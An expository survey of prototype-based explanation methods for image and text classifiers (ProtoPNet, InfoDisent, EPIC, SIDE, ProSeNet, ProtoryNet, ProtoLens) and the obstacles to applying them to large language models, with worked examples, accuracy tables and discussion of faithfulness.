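# Prototype explanations inside large language models

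## What is a prototype explanation, and what does a language model offer it to work on?

A prototype explanation justifies a model's output by pointing to learned reference cases that the input resembles. Radiologists reason similarly when they compare a suspected tumor with typical tumor images, as do birdwatchers who identify a sparrow by its head and wing bars. Computer scientists call the general method case-based reasoning. In a neural network, each reference case is a vector (a list of numbers) called a prototype. It stands for a group of similar cases, and a few training examples show a person what the group is. The network also turns a photograph or sentence into a vector, so it can compute the input's distance from each prototype and derive its answer from those distances.

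Most explanation methods start from a finished model. Some mark the pixels or words that most affected the output. Others train a simpler model, called a surrogate, to imitate the original, and then explain the surrogate. In *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) objected that these explanations come from a separate modeling exercise, in which an analyst can easily produce several convincing accounts of one decision, none of them correct. They instead built the comparison with prototypes into the network itself.

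Their test case was handwritten digits. An encoder compresses each image into a code of 40 numbers. A prototype layer computes the squared distance from this code to each of 15 prototypes, and a last layer weights the distances and sums them into one score per digit. A decoder trained to turn codes back into images also turns each prototype into a picture that a person can inspect. To keep the prototypes close to the data, two terms in the training objective penalize prototypes that lie far from every training image and training images that lie far from every prototype. The network classified 99.22% of the test digits correctly, against 99.23% for an ordinary convolutional network without prototypes.

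### ProtoPNet step by step

The decoder failed to produce realistic images of natural photographs, which are more complex than digits. A prototype of a whole photograph is also too coarse to tell one sparrow from another. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) dropped the decoder and compared parts of images instead. Its classifier, ProtoPNet (short for prototypical part network), became the template for most later work.

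ProtoPNet begins with a backbone, the main network that turns an image into vectors. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the backbone produces a feature map, a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each of the 49 cells, or patches, holds a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers that describes one region of the photograph. A prototype is a vector of the same length. Chen and colleagues gave each of 200 bird species ten prototypes, 2,000 in all.

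The network then compares every patch $z$ with every prototype $p_j$, converts the distance into a similarity, and keeps only the best match:

$$s_j = \max_{z}\ \log\frac{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+1}{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+\epsilon}$$

The constant $\epsilon$ is small and positive, so the similarity score is large when some patch almost coincides with the prototype and falls toward zero as the distance grows. For each class, the network then multiplies each similarity score by a weight and adds up the results. This sum is the class's logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

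To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose that each vector has two numbers and that a photograph yields four patches: the head at (0.9, 0.2), the wing at (0.1, 0.8), the breast at (0.5, 0.5) and the background at (0.2, 0.1). The two classes are the clay-colored sparrow, which has a head prototype at (0.8, 0.2) and a wing prototype at (0.1, 0.6), and Brewer's sparrow, which has a head prototype at (0.9, 0.6). Each prototype has weight 1 for its own class and −0.5 for the other, and $\epsilon$ is 0.0001.

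| Prototype | Closest patch | Squared distance | Similarity | Adds to clay-colored | Adds to Brewer's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clay-colored head | Head | 0.01 | 4.605 | 4.605 | −2.303 |
| Clay-colored wing | Wing | 0.04 | 3.256 | 3.256 | −1.628 |
| Brewer's head | Head | 0.16 | 1.980 | −0.990 | 1.980 |
| Logit | | | | 6.87 | −1.95 |

The clay-colored sparrow scores highest, and the table is the explanation. It shows which prototype head and wing the bird's own head and wing resemble, and how many points each resemblance contributed. Real scores are about this size. In an illustration by Chen and colleagues, a clay-colored sparrow scored 3.954 on a head prototype from its own species and 1.447 on a head prototype from Brewer's sparrow.

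Training has three stages. Gradient descent first adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together, with the class weights fixed at 1 and −0.5 as above. The objective penalizes wrong answers as usual, but it also rewards a training image for having some patch near a prototype of its own species and penalizes patches near the prototypes of other species. Projection then replaces each prototype with the vector of the nearest patch from a training image of the same class, so ProtoPNet can show that patch of the photograph as the prototype's picture. The last stage refits only the class weights and pushes the negative ones toward zero, so that the classification depends less on what the bird does not resemble.

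Projection moves a prototype from where training placed it, which could reduce accuracy. If the clay-colored head prototype moves from (0.80, 0.20) to a training patch at (0.79, 0.23), its similarity to the photograph drops from 4.605 to 4.348 and the class logit drops from 6.87 to 6.61, but the prediction stays the same. Chen and colleagues proved more generally that a correct prediction does not change if projection moves the prototypes only slightly and the two highest logits are far enough apart. Across six backbones, ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same backbone without prototypes, and it was more accurate with two of them.

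ProtoPNet needs its own training run. Later work, such as *InfoDisent* (Struski, Rymarczyk and Tabor, 2024), extracts prototypes from existing image networks.

### What a language model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how the standard design, the transformer, processes them. A lookup table converts each token into a vector, and the vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step adds information from other positions in the text to each vector, and a feed-forward step adds the result of a calculation on that vector alone. The vector for one token position at one layer is called a hidden state.

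The language-model head follows the last layer. It is a matrix $W$ with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying it by the final hidden state $z$ gives the logits, $\ell = Wz$, one for each possible next token. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the system uses these to draw the next token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Two features of this design matter for prototypes. First, it provides many hidden states to work on. In the 32-layer model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines, a 20-token sentence produces 640 hidden states, one for each position after each layer, and each is a vector of 4,096 numbers. Second, the last step is linear, so if a hidden state is the sum of several vectors, its logits are the sum of what each vector contributes through $W$. If we can write a hidden state as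 a sum of prototypes, we can therefore calculate how much each prototype contributes to every token's score, much as the table above does for birds.

Language models come in two main kinds. In an encoder, such as BERT, every token can draw on every other token, while in a decoder each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it (*Not All Attention Is Equal*, 2026). Some models combine the two. Encoders learn by filling in masked words, and decoders learn by predicting the next token. The models behind chatbots are decoders, but encoders are still widely used to sort and retrieve text. Users downloaded the basic version of BERT 90 million times in March 2025, according to *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025).

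Weller and colleagues trained encoders and decoders in pairs that differed only in the attention pattern and the training task. The encoders did better at classification and the decoders at generating text. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, an encoder with 400 million parameters beat a decoder with a billion, even after the decoder received a further 50 billion tokens of encoder-style training. The difference between the two designs affects what a prototype can represent, because an encoder's hidden states can all reflect the complete text. In a decoder, only the last position has access to the complete text, and its hidden state is used to predict what comes next. A result about prototypes in BERT, which is an encoder, may therefore not hold for a chatbot built on a decoder.

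### Prototypes, centroids, neighbors and sparse features

Researchers use the word "prototype" loosely, and Li and colleagues complained that it was overloaded. A toy case helps distinguish a prototype from related concepts. In it, three training examples of one class have hidden states that, reduced to two numbers each, are (1, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 1).

The centroid of the class is the average of the three, about (1.33, 1.33), and coincides with none of them. A centroid is the simplest kind of prototype because computing it takes only averaging. *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities* (Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2026) uses the two words interchangeably. But a class has only one centroid. It can have ten prototypes, as in ProtoPNet, and training can put each of them where it best helps the prediction.

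The nearest training example to a new input at (1.8, 1.1) is (2, 1). Anyone with a store of hidden states can look up such a neighbor for any finished model. The lookup doesn't affect the model's answer, whereas a ProtoPNet-style classifier uses its prototypes to compute the answer. Projection makes each prototype identical to one training example, so the calculation uses a real example. Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2023) use the term differently in *Proto-lm*, a text classifier. They "project" a prototype by finding the nearest training text and attaching its words as a label, without moving the vector. How well the label fits then depends on the prototype's grounding, that is, how close it lies to the representations of real examples. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) don't use projection in *Prototype Language Models*. They argue that a stretch of training text has only one actual next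 token but its hidden state represents a range of possible ones, so they prefer a prototype at the center of a cluster of contexts.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to represent a language model's hidden states as a few active features from a large dictionary, while the language model stays fixed. In the notation of *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the encoder maps a hidden state $x$ to $f(x)=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}})$, a long list of activations that are nearly all zero, and the decoder rebuilds the hidden state as $\hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}f(x)+b_{\text{dec}}$. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and few active features, and needs no labels. Each feature corresponds to a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, a direction that the decoder scales by the feature's activation.

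Such a direction need not resemble any real case. In the toy example, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) rebuild all three hidden states exactly, with (2, 1) as twice the first plus the second, yet no training example points along either direction. Researchers work out afterwards what a feature means, usually from the inputs that activate it most. Ley and colleagues distinguish prototypes from these features by their training objective, which pulls each prototype toward the hidden states of real tokens, something a sparse dictionary does not require. The distinction may be less clear for large dictionaries. Dictionaries have grown from 4,096 features to 34 million, and *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a larger one tends to replace "red" and "circle" with the single feature "red circle". A feature that narrow starts to resemble a prototype of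 a small group of cases.

Prototype explanations are also easy to confuse with prototypical networks because the names are similar. In *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017) wanted to classify images into new classes from one to five examples of each. Their network averages the vectors of the examples in each class. The average is called a prototype, and the network assigns a new image to the class with the nearest one. They judged the method by its accuracy and didn't claim that it explained anything. With five examples for each of five classes, it was right 68.2% of the time on a standard benchmark, against 60.6% for the best earlier method in their comparison. They also showed that, with squared Euclidean distance, the method is equivalent to a linear classifier with weights $2c_k$ and offset $-c_k^\top c_k$, where $c_k$ is the class average. Calling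 an average a prototype therefore adds nothing to what an ordinary output layer could provide. The explanatory value has to come from a vector that people can recognize as a kind of case.

### Faithfulness, and why resemblance is not enough

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights reveal nothing about how the system reached its answers.

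A large training set will almost always contain an example that resembles the input, and people will find the match plausible whether or not that example played any part in the output. A nearest neighbor looked up after the fact is fully open to this objection. Prototype networks are less open to it because their logits are sums of prototype scores. For this reason, Das, Gupta and colleagues (2022) call the explanations in *PROTOTEX*, which brought the design of Li and colleagues to text, "faithful by design." Jacovi and Goldberg had already warned against taking such claims on trust, arguing that claims of inherent interpretability should be verified with the same tests as any other explanation.

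Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested ProtoPNet's claim in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*. They took bird photographs that the network classified correctly and added noise too faint for a person to notice. The predicted class stayed the same, but a prototype of a bird's head now matched the bird's stomach more strongly than it had matched the head before. In a second experiment, they compressed the training images of half the species as low-quality JPEG files. The trained network found strong matches in compressed test images, but the similarity scores fell sharply for uncompressed versions that look the same to people. The network had learned to use traces of compression, while its explanation still showed a picture of a bird part.

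The network did use the scores in these experiments, but the closeness of two vectors was not enough to conclude that two things looked alike. The backbone determines which vectors are close, and the explanation leaves the backbone out. A language model with prototypes at its output has the same problem on a larger scale, because dozens of layers process the input before any comparison takes place. Hoffmann and colleagues found that training on perturbed images made the matches more robust but somewhat reduced accuracy.

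Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation can be perfectly faithful, and they ask researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks and inputs. They reject human judgment as a measure of faithfulness because people can only judge plausibility. Prototypes allow a more direct test, which Xie and colleagues used on their text classifier. They set the weights of the prototypes in the explanation to zero and recorded how much the model's confidence in its answer changed.

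## How are prototypes taken from a pretrained image network, and what breaks when the method is moved to text?

ProtoPNet's method would require training a new large language model just to get prototype explanations, which few groups could afford. InfoDisent is a more natural candidate for text because it starts from a pretrained network.

### InfoDisent step by step

The backbone of an ordinary image classifier produces a feature map, a grid with $d$ numbers at each position. The values that one of these numbers takes across the grid form a channel. The output layer averages each channel over the grid and multiplies the resulting vector by a matrix $A$, which has one row per class, to get the logits. Each channel's contribution to a class's logit is easy to compute, but its meaning is harder to understand because a channel in a trained network often responds to several unrelated things.

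Struski and colleagues freeze the backbone and train a new output layer, which first multiplies the vector at every position by a $d \times d$ orthogonal matrix $U$. This rotates the space without changing lengths or angles, so the distances between patches stay the same. Training can therefore improve the axes without distorting what the backbone has learned.

The second step reduces each new channel $K$ to a single number:

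$$\text{mxpool}(K)=\max(\text{ReLU}(K))-\max(\text{ReLU}(-K))$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so the formula takes the channel's largest positive value and subtracts the size of its most negative one. The result depends on at most two positions in the grid, whereas an average uses all of them. Struski and colleagues intend this restriction as an information bottleneck that pushes each channel toward one localized concept. Gradient descent cannot adjust an all-or-nothing choice of position, so they train with a soft, randomized choice and gradually harden it. A class matrix $A$ with no negative entries then turns the pooled values into logits.

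Suppose that a photograph yields three patches with two channels each, and that training arrives at the rotation

$$U=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\\-0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

| Patch | Original channels | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Head | (3, 4) | (5, 0) |
| Wing | (−4, 3) | (0, 5) |
| Breast | (2, 1) | (2, −1) |

Before the rotation, the head and the wing both have large values in both channels. After it, the first channel responds mainly to the head and the second to the wing. Pooling gives 5 for the first channel and 5 − 1 = 4 for the second. A class with weights 0.6 and 0.5 gets 3 points from the head channel and 2 from the wing channel, for a logit of 5.

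To show what a channel stands for, InfoDisent finds the five training images that activate it most and draws a box around the strongest patch in each. It explains its prediction for a new photograph by showing the five channels that contributed most, each with its row of five patches. For a photograph of an agaric mushroom, Struski and colleagues interpret the rows as a cap, a white stem, a reddish shine, a strawberry-like texture and mossy ground.

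In InfoDisent, a prototype is a row of $U$. A channel's value at a position is the dot product of that row with the patch's vector, so it measures how far the vector extends in the row's direction. Unlike ProtoPNet, InfoDisent does not pull its prototypes toward real patches during training. Two patches can score equally high on one channel and differ on all the others, so an InfoDisent prototype is more like a sparse autoencoder feature than like the stored sparrow head in ProtoPNet.

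### The cost in accuracy

Struski and colleagues were the first to apply prototypes of image parts to all of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They write that InfoDisent matches the accuracy of the original networks. Their results for three transformers roughly support this. Later results for convolutional networks in *EPIC* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2025) do not, although two people worked on both papers.

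| Backbone | Original accuracy | With InfoDisent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 73.3% | 64.1% | Borycki and colleagues |
| ResNet-50 | 80.8% | 67.8% | Borycki and colleagues |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 66.6% | Borycki and colleagues |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.4% | 82.8% | Borycki and colleagues |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.1% | 79.2% | Struski and colleagues |
| Swin-S | 83.4% | 81.4% | Struski and colleagues |
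| MaxViT | 83.4% | 83.3% | Struski and colleagues |

The loss in accuracy ranges from 0.1 to 13 points, but it mostly disappears on smaller datasets. With a ResNet-34 backbone, InfoDisent was 2.3 points more accurate than the original on uncropped bird photographs and 0.6 points less accurate on dogs. Someone using InfoDisent on a ResNet-50 trained for ImageNet would get explanations of a noticeably less accurate classifier.

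### EPIC, SIDE and ProtoLIP

EPIC removes the loss by keeping the original average. Averaging is linear, so rotating the patches and then averaging them gives the same result as averaging first and then rotating. If the new class matrix is $AU^{-1}$, the inverse cancels the rotation and every logit stays the same. InfoDisent can't do this because taking a maximum is not linear.

No choice of $U$ affects the predictions, so Borycki and colleagues choose EPIC's rotation using a measure called purity. The purity of channel $k$ is $p_k/\lVert p\rVert$, where $p$ is the full vector at the position where the channel is strongest. It equals 1 when every other channel is zero there. In the toy example, the rotation raises the head patch's purity on the first channel from 3/5 to 5/5. Training raises the purity of each channel on the images that activate it most, starting with 100 images per channel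 and ending with five. Training runs for 20 epochs, with a search for new images every two epochs, and takes up to 16 hours on one graphics processor for ImageNet. EPIC requires a network that ends in an average and a single linear layer.

*SIDE* (Dubovik, Struski and colleagues, 2025) addresses two other weaknesses of InfoDisent. First, InfoDisent cannot have more prototypes than channels, and a common transformer has 768 channels, fewer than one for each ImageNet class. Second, most of the channels take part in every prediction. In one of the paper's examples, 21 of the 768 channels had activations above 0.2. The top four supplied only 30% of the class's score, so showing only those four would have left out most of the calculation. *Tell me why* (2025), which builds prototype classifiers on large pretrained vision models, proposes reporting with every explanation the fraction of the prediction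 that the displayed prototypes account for.

SIDE first expands the channels with a trainable linear map, to as many as 2,048. It then removes most of the connections between prototypes and classes, keeping a fixed number of the largest weights (ten per class on average in the main version), and retrains the rest of the output layer to recover accuracy. It also replaces softmax with a separate probability for each class, so a photo of a python can score highly for several kinds of snake. On a SwinV2-S backbone with an original accuracy of 83.4%, SIDE reached 82.6% with an average of 8.6 prototypes per image, while InfoDisent reached 81.4% with all 768 prototypes. Dubovik and colleagues also used FunnyBirds, a set of synthetic birds from which researchers can delete a beak or a wing to check whether an explanation identified the parts that mattered. SIDE did better than InfoDisent on this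 check and on whether the explanation covered all the important parts.

*ProtoLIP* (Zhu, Faust and colleagues, 2026) brings in text by attaching 512 prototypes to a frozen vision-language model, a network that scores how well a caption fits an image. A language model first sorts the objects named in training captions into 39 families, such as humans, vehicles and animals, and each family gets 13 or 14 prototypes. The caption "a woman riding a bicycle" activates the human and vehicle families. For each active prototype, the model collects evidence from the image patches that resemble it and compares this evidence with the vector for the complete caption. The matching score is the sum of the prototypes' contributions, so it divides exactly among prototypes and among image regions.

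On one benchmark, when the caption named a single object, ProtoLIP's strongest evidence fell inside that object 59.4% of the time, compared with 42.6% for the original model. ProtoLIP was also better at telling matching from non-matching pairs, but it was worse at retrieval. On Flickr30K, it ranked the correct image first in 11.1% of searches, compared with 14.8% for the original. Averaging the two models' scores more than recovered the loss, but the averaged score no longer divides exactly among the prototypes. The more important limit for text is that all 512 prototypes are visual. The caption is a single vector that selects and weights them, and ProtoLIP does not explain how the language side produced that vector.

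### Does closeness in the network match what people see?

All of these methods depend on how the backbone measures similarity. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that the network should rate two patches as similar exactly when a person would. In their noise experiment, the network matched patches that look different to people, and in their experiment with compressed images, it rated patches that look alike as different. They call for caution, and they worry more about medical scans than about birds, because anyone can spot a head matched to a stomach, but people lack the experience to notice such errors in scans.

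These were selected examples, so it was unclear how common the problem was. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, measured it on bird photographs with 15 annotated body parts. For each prototype and test image, they drew a box of fixed size around the strongest match and noted which parts fell inside. They called a prototype consistent if the same part was in the box for at least 80% of the test images of its species. Between 15.1% and 31.6% of ProtoPNet's prototypes were consistent, depending on the backbone. They also measured stability, the share of images in which the box covered the same parts after they added random noise. ProtoPNet scored between 53.8% and 60.4%.

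So most of ProtoPNet's prototypes did not pick out one body part, even without an attack. Huang and colleagues identified two causes. Deep layers lose spatial information, so the cell a prototype matches may not describe the region in the box. ProtoPNet's negative weights also create a conflict between similar species. A wing prototype for the chipping sparrow must match that bird's wing but not the almost identical wing of the field sparrow.

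They trained the deep layers to keep the spatial pattern of the shallow ones and let each prototype count only toward its own class. Together with other changes to the training, this raised consistency to between 56.5% and 72.0%. Accuracy also rose, from about 78–80% to between 82.5% and 86.5%, which is good evidence that a prototype network can be made more interpretable without losing accuracy. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) reports consistency 3.8 to 9.4 points above earlier methods on four backbones, with even larger gains in stability on most of them. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) found that training on deliberately perturbed inputs made the prototypes of an audio version of ProtoPNet considerably more stable under attack.

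These replies are only partly satisfactory. The consistency score measures where a prototype matches but not what it responds to there, so a prototype that always lands on the head because of compression artifacts around the head would pass. *Birds look like cars* (2025) describes an attack in which someone runs the projection step on unrelated images, leaving the network with uninformative prototypes. Two of the remedies, aligning the layers and training on perturbed inputs, change the backbone. InfoDisent and EPIC freeze the backbone, so they inherit whatever similarities its features already encode.

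### InfoDisent on a decoder

The largest version of GPT-2 has hidden states of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. In a decoder with these dimensions, the hidden states after the last layer replace the feature map, token positions replace image patches, and the next token replaces the class.

Freezing the backbone works for text as it does for images, and so does the rotation, since we can multiply every hidden state by a 1,600 by 1,600 orthogonal matrix. Pooling is a problem because of how decoders are designed. An image's class belongs to the whole image, so it makes sense to pool evidence from every position, but a decoder predicts the next token from the last position alone. In "The capital of France is", the final hidden state at "capital" holds the model's prediction for the word after it, which is already in the prompt. If we pooled over all positions, evidence for "of"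 would compete with evidence for "Paris".

The obvious substitute is to use only the last position. But then the pooling formula does nothing, because the largest positive value minus the size of the largest negative value of a single number is the number itself. That removes the bottleneck, and with it the only thing that made one rotation better than another. For any rotation $U$ and language-model head $W$, the matrix $A=WU^{\top}$ gives

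$$AUz = WU^{\top}Uz = Wz$$

Every rotation can therefore reproduce the original logits, and a training objective based on prediction has no reason to prefer one with interpretable channels.

InfoDisent's ban on negative weights does not help either. Dubovik and colleagues point out that adding the same constant to all logits does not change the softmax output. We can therefore add any number to a whole column of $A$ without changing the probabilities, and a large enough number makes every entry in the column non-negative.

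For example, suppose a hidden state (2, 1) gives the tokens "cat" and "dog" logits of 2 and 1. The rotation above turns the state into (2, −1), and the matching weights are (0.6, −0.8) for "cat" and (0.8, 0.6) for "dog". Adding 0.8 to both tokens' second weights removes the negative weight. The logits become 1.2 and 0.2, which are still one point apart, so the probabilities are the same. But the explanation changes, because the second channel used to add 0.8 to the "cat" logit and now adds nothing. Computing a separate probability for each class, as SIDE does, would prevent this, but a language model needs probabilities that sum to one.

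EPIC offers a better substitute. A decoder meets EPIC's structural requirement because averaging over one position leaves that position unchanged, and the language-model head is a single linear layer. The rotation could then be chosen for purity without changing any prediction. It is unclear how much purity would achieve on text, because EPIC measures it only on the few examples that activate a channel most. A hidden state carries grammar, topic and tone at once, so an ordinary sentence might still activate hundreds of channels even if each channel's top examples were pure.

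#### Too few channels, or too many weights

A rotation of a 1,600-dimensional space has 1,600 channels, about one for every 31 tokens in the vocabulary. Many interpretability researchers think that language models represent more features than they have dimensions by giving the features nearly perpendicular directions. If so, no rotation can give each feature its own channel. The large dictionaries of sparse autoencoders fit this view but don't prove it, since researchers choose the dictionary size. The evidence from images is also indirect. SIDE used more prototypes than InfoDisent and was more accurate, but it also changed the training objective and the class probabilities, so we can't attribute the gain to the number of prototypes.

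SIDE's expansion is the natural remedy, but a linear map alone would turn 1,600 numbers into 16,384 that are nearly all non-zero. A further step would have to set most of them to zero for each token, and the few left might not account for the whole hidden state.

More prototypes also make the class matrix larger. ProtoPNet's matrix for 2,000 prototypes and 200 bird species has 400,000 weights. With 16,384 prototypes and a vocabulary of 50,257, the same design needs

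$$16{,}384 \times 50{,}257 = 823{,}410{,}688$$

weights, more than half as many as the 1.558 billion in the rest of the model. The system would also have to use all of them for every token it generates, unless it skipped the inactive prototypes. Ley and colleagues avoid this by storing prototypes as vectors in the hidden space and reusing the existing language-model head, which takes $16{,}384 \times 1{,}600$, or about 26 million, additional weights.

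The ratio between the two figures is 50,257 to 1,600, or about 31 to 1, whatever the number of prototypes. The class matrix is larger than the head it replaces only when we want more prototypes than dimensions, because with 1,600 channels the two are the same size. If pruning as in SIDE left ten weights per token, the final matrix would have about 500,000 weights. But SIDE starts training with every connection active, so the full matrix would still have to fit in memory at the start.

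#### Showing a prototype of text

The last step is to show a person five training examples for each channel. In an image, a box around a patch can show the relevant part, such as a bird's head. A token doesn't isolate a part of a text in the same way, because its hidden state can also contain information from other words. For example, the hidden state at "bank" in "She rowed to the bank" contains information about rowing, which would be lost if the person saw only the word "bank".

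This difference between images and text is one of degree. Huang and colleagues tested whether positions that resemble each other in an image network's shallow layers also do so in its deep layers. On a scale where 100% is perfect agreement, ResNet-34 scored 12.4% before they trained it to keep the two aligned. The vision transformers that Struski and colleagues used also mix information between patches through attention. The loss of alignment has been measured for images, but for text we infer it from how attention works, and its size depends on how much context a given hidden state holds. We could display the whole passage with the token marked, as InfoDisent displays the whole photograph with a box, but the reader would have to guess which earlier words mattered.

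Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, define a prototype as a typical way a trained image network reaches a prediction, so they don't need image parts. For each training image, they calculate how much every neuron in a chosen layer contributed to the predicted class. They then group these lists of contributions within each class, take the center of each group as a prototype, and illustrate it with the nearest training image. The groups revealed tigers mislabeled as "tiger cat" and dogs that the network recognized partly by their tennis balls. A decoder version could group the contributions at the last position without cropping anything, but it would still need groups for each of the 50,257 tokens it can predict, many of them rare.

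Both approaches need the training data. ImageNet is public, but many developers of language models do not release their training text. Borycki and colleagues cite missing training data as one reason earlier prototype networks cannot explain systems already in use, yet EPIC also draws its examples from the training set. A public collection of text could be used instead. Its passages would show what activates a channel, but they could no longer be presented as cases the model had learned from. Even with the original text, the search takes a lot of computation. Repeating it every two epochs, as EPIC does, would mean running the model over the entire collection about ten times.

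If the search succeeds and returns five passages, the objection from vision applies with some force. A viewer notices when a head prototype lands on a stomach, but a mismatch in text is easier to miss because five passages nearly always have something in common. A reader who sees that all five are about medicine may not notice that the channel responds to an opening parenthesis. This, too, is an argument by analogy with the image experiments.

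The passages matter because there is no direct way to read a prototype vector. A language model has no counterpart to the component that turned Li and colleagues' digit prototypes back into pictures. Multiplying the prototype by the language-model head gives a score for every token, and the highest-scoring tokens are often informative, but they indicate which words the prototype makes more likely to come next, not which passages it represents. Very different passages can lead to the same prediction. A prototype that favors "bank" might represent passages about rivers, passages about loans, or any passage that has just used the word.

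## What would a prototype of text be?

A ProtoPNet prototype stands for one part of a bird, and the grid of the feature map sets its size. Text has no such grid, so the designer must choose a unit. Researchers have built prototypes of whole texts, sentences, short spans and single token positions. A smaller unit shows more precisely what the input has in common with the prototype, but it can leave out context that reverses the meaning.

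### Whole texts

*Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes* (Ming, Qu and colleagues, 2019) was the first paper to apply prototype networks to sequences such as text. Its system, ProSeNet, uses an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one word at a time and updates a single vector after each. The vector after the last word represents the whole text. ProSeNet turns the squared distance $d^2$ between this vector and each prototype into a similarity, $e^{-d^2}$, which is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 for distant ones. As in ProtoPNet, each class score is a weighted sum of the similarities, though ProSeNet allows no negative weights. Also as in ProtoPNet, projection ties each prototype to a real training text.

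For the review "pizza is good but service is extremely slow", two prototypes explain the negative verdict. "Good food but worst service" has a similarity of 0.69 and a weight of 2.1, while "service is really slow" has a similarity of 0.30 and a weight of 1.1. Multiplying each similarity by its weight gives 1.45 and 0.33, which add 1.78 points to the negative class. The first match depends on the contrast between food and service, which neither half of the review contains alone.

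ProSeNet classified 95.5% of restaurant reviews correctly as positive or negative, compared with 95.6% for an LSTM without prototypes. But all of these reviews had fewer than 25 words. A longer review might praise the food, complain about the waiter and object to the bill. Any stored review that resembles it will also cover several subjects, and the reader can't tell which one produced the match. Ming and colleagues reduced the problem by deleting words from each prototype while keeping its vector close to the original. This shortened the average prototype from 20.1 words to 15.1 without a significant change in accuracy. Two later methods, PROTOTEX and Proto-lm, also compare whole inputs.

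### Sentences and the path between them

*Interpretable Text Classification Via Prototype Trajectory* (Hong, Baek and Wang, 2020) describes ProtoryNet, which compares a text with its prototypes one sentence at a time. A pretrained encoder turns each sentence into a vector of 512 numbers. ProtoryNet finds the closest of its prototypes (initially 200) and sets the similarities to all the others to zero. An LSTM then classifies the text from the sequence of matches. It receives only which prototype was closest to each sentence and how similar the two were, so nothing else in the text can affect the classification.

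Hong and colleagues call this sequence a prototype trajectory. To plot it, they feed each prototype to the trained network by itself and record the output, which runs from 0 for negative to 1 for positive. One negative restaurant review produced the following trajectory.

| Sentence in the review | Closest prototype | Prototype's score |
|---|---|---|
| "I used to LOVE this place" | "I love this place" | 0.972 |
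| "But the service was TERRIBLE" | "Food was terrible" | 0.011 |
| A slow waitress put her finger in the food | Staff finally brought the food and left | 0.027 |
| "I won't be coming back" | "I won't be going back" | 0.011 |

The path shows where the review turns negative, which a single stored review could not. But the matches are loose. "Used to" hints at a complaint, and the prototype has no such hint. The complaint about service matched a complaint about food. In another review, "Yes, it's pricey but well worth it" matched a prototype about taking one's money elsewhere, with a score of 0.028, although the customer was recommending the restaurant. ProtoryNet still correctly classified that review as positive.

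It could do so because the LSTM uses the order of the matches. When Hong and colleagues averaged the scores of the matched prototypes instead, accuracy on restaurant reviews fell from 96.2% to 80.2%. A readable decision tree reached 92.3%. So the path contains useful information, but the explanation doesn't show how the LSTM combines the steps in the path, whereas ProSeNet's explanation is a sum that readers can check.

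Hong and colleagues also wanted a list of prototypes short enough to read. In a model for Amazon reviews, 92 of the 200 prototypes were not the closest match for any sentence in the validation data, while one was the closest match for more than 40% of the sentences. They removed the rarely used prototypes and retrained the later layers. The restaurant model kept its accuracy with only 15 prototypes. Fifteen sentences are quick to read, but they cannot closely resemble everything customers write, which probably explains some of the loose matches.

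The choice of unit also affected accuracy. On restaurant reviews of 25 words or more, ProtoryNet with a frozen encoder scored 94.9% and ProSeNet 93.1%. On shorter reviews, ProtoryNet scored 86.3% and ProSeNet 94.3%.

### Spans within a sentence

A sentence can also be too large a unit. Wei and Zhu (2024), in *Advancing Interpretability in Text Classification through Prototype Learning*, give the example of a sentence that praises a film's visuals and criticizes its plot, for which a sentence prototype might capture only the general sentiment. Their system, published as *ProtoLens* (2025), looks for a separate span of the review for each prototype.

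ProtoLens slides a window of a few words along the text; five words worked best. It computes the cosine similarity between each window and the prototype, which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A small network uses these similarities to estimate the position and width of the best match. ProtoLens then masks the rest of the text, encodes the remaining words and compares the new vector with the prototype. It bases its prediction on a weighted sum over all prototypes.

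Wei and Zhu give the prototypes a readable meaning by grouping the training sentences into clusters and keeping the 50 sentences nearest each center as candidates. During training, each prototype moves toward the average of its three closest candidates. The reader sees those three sentences in full, although the method cuts the input into spans.

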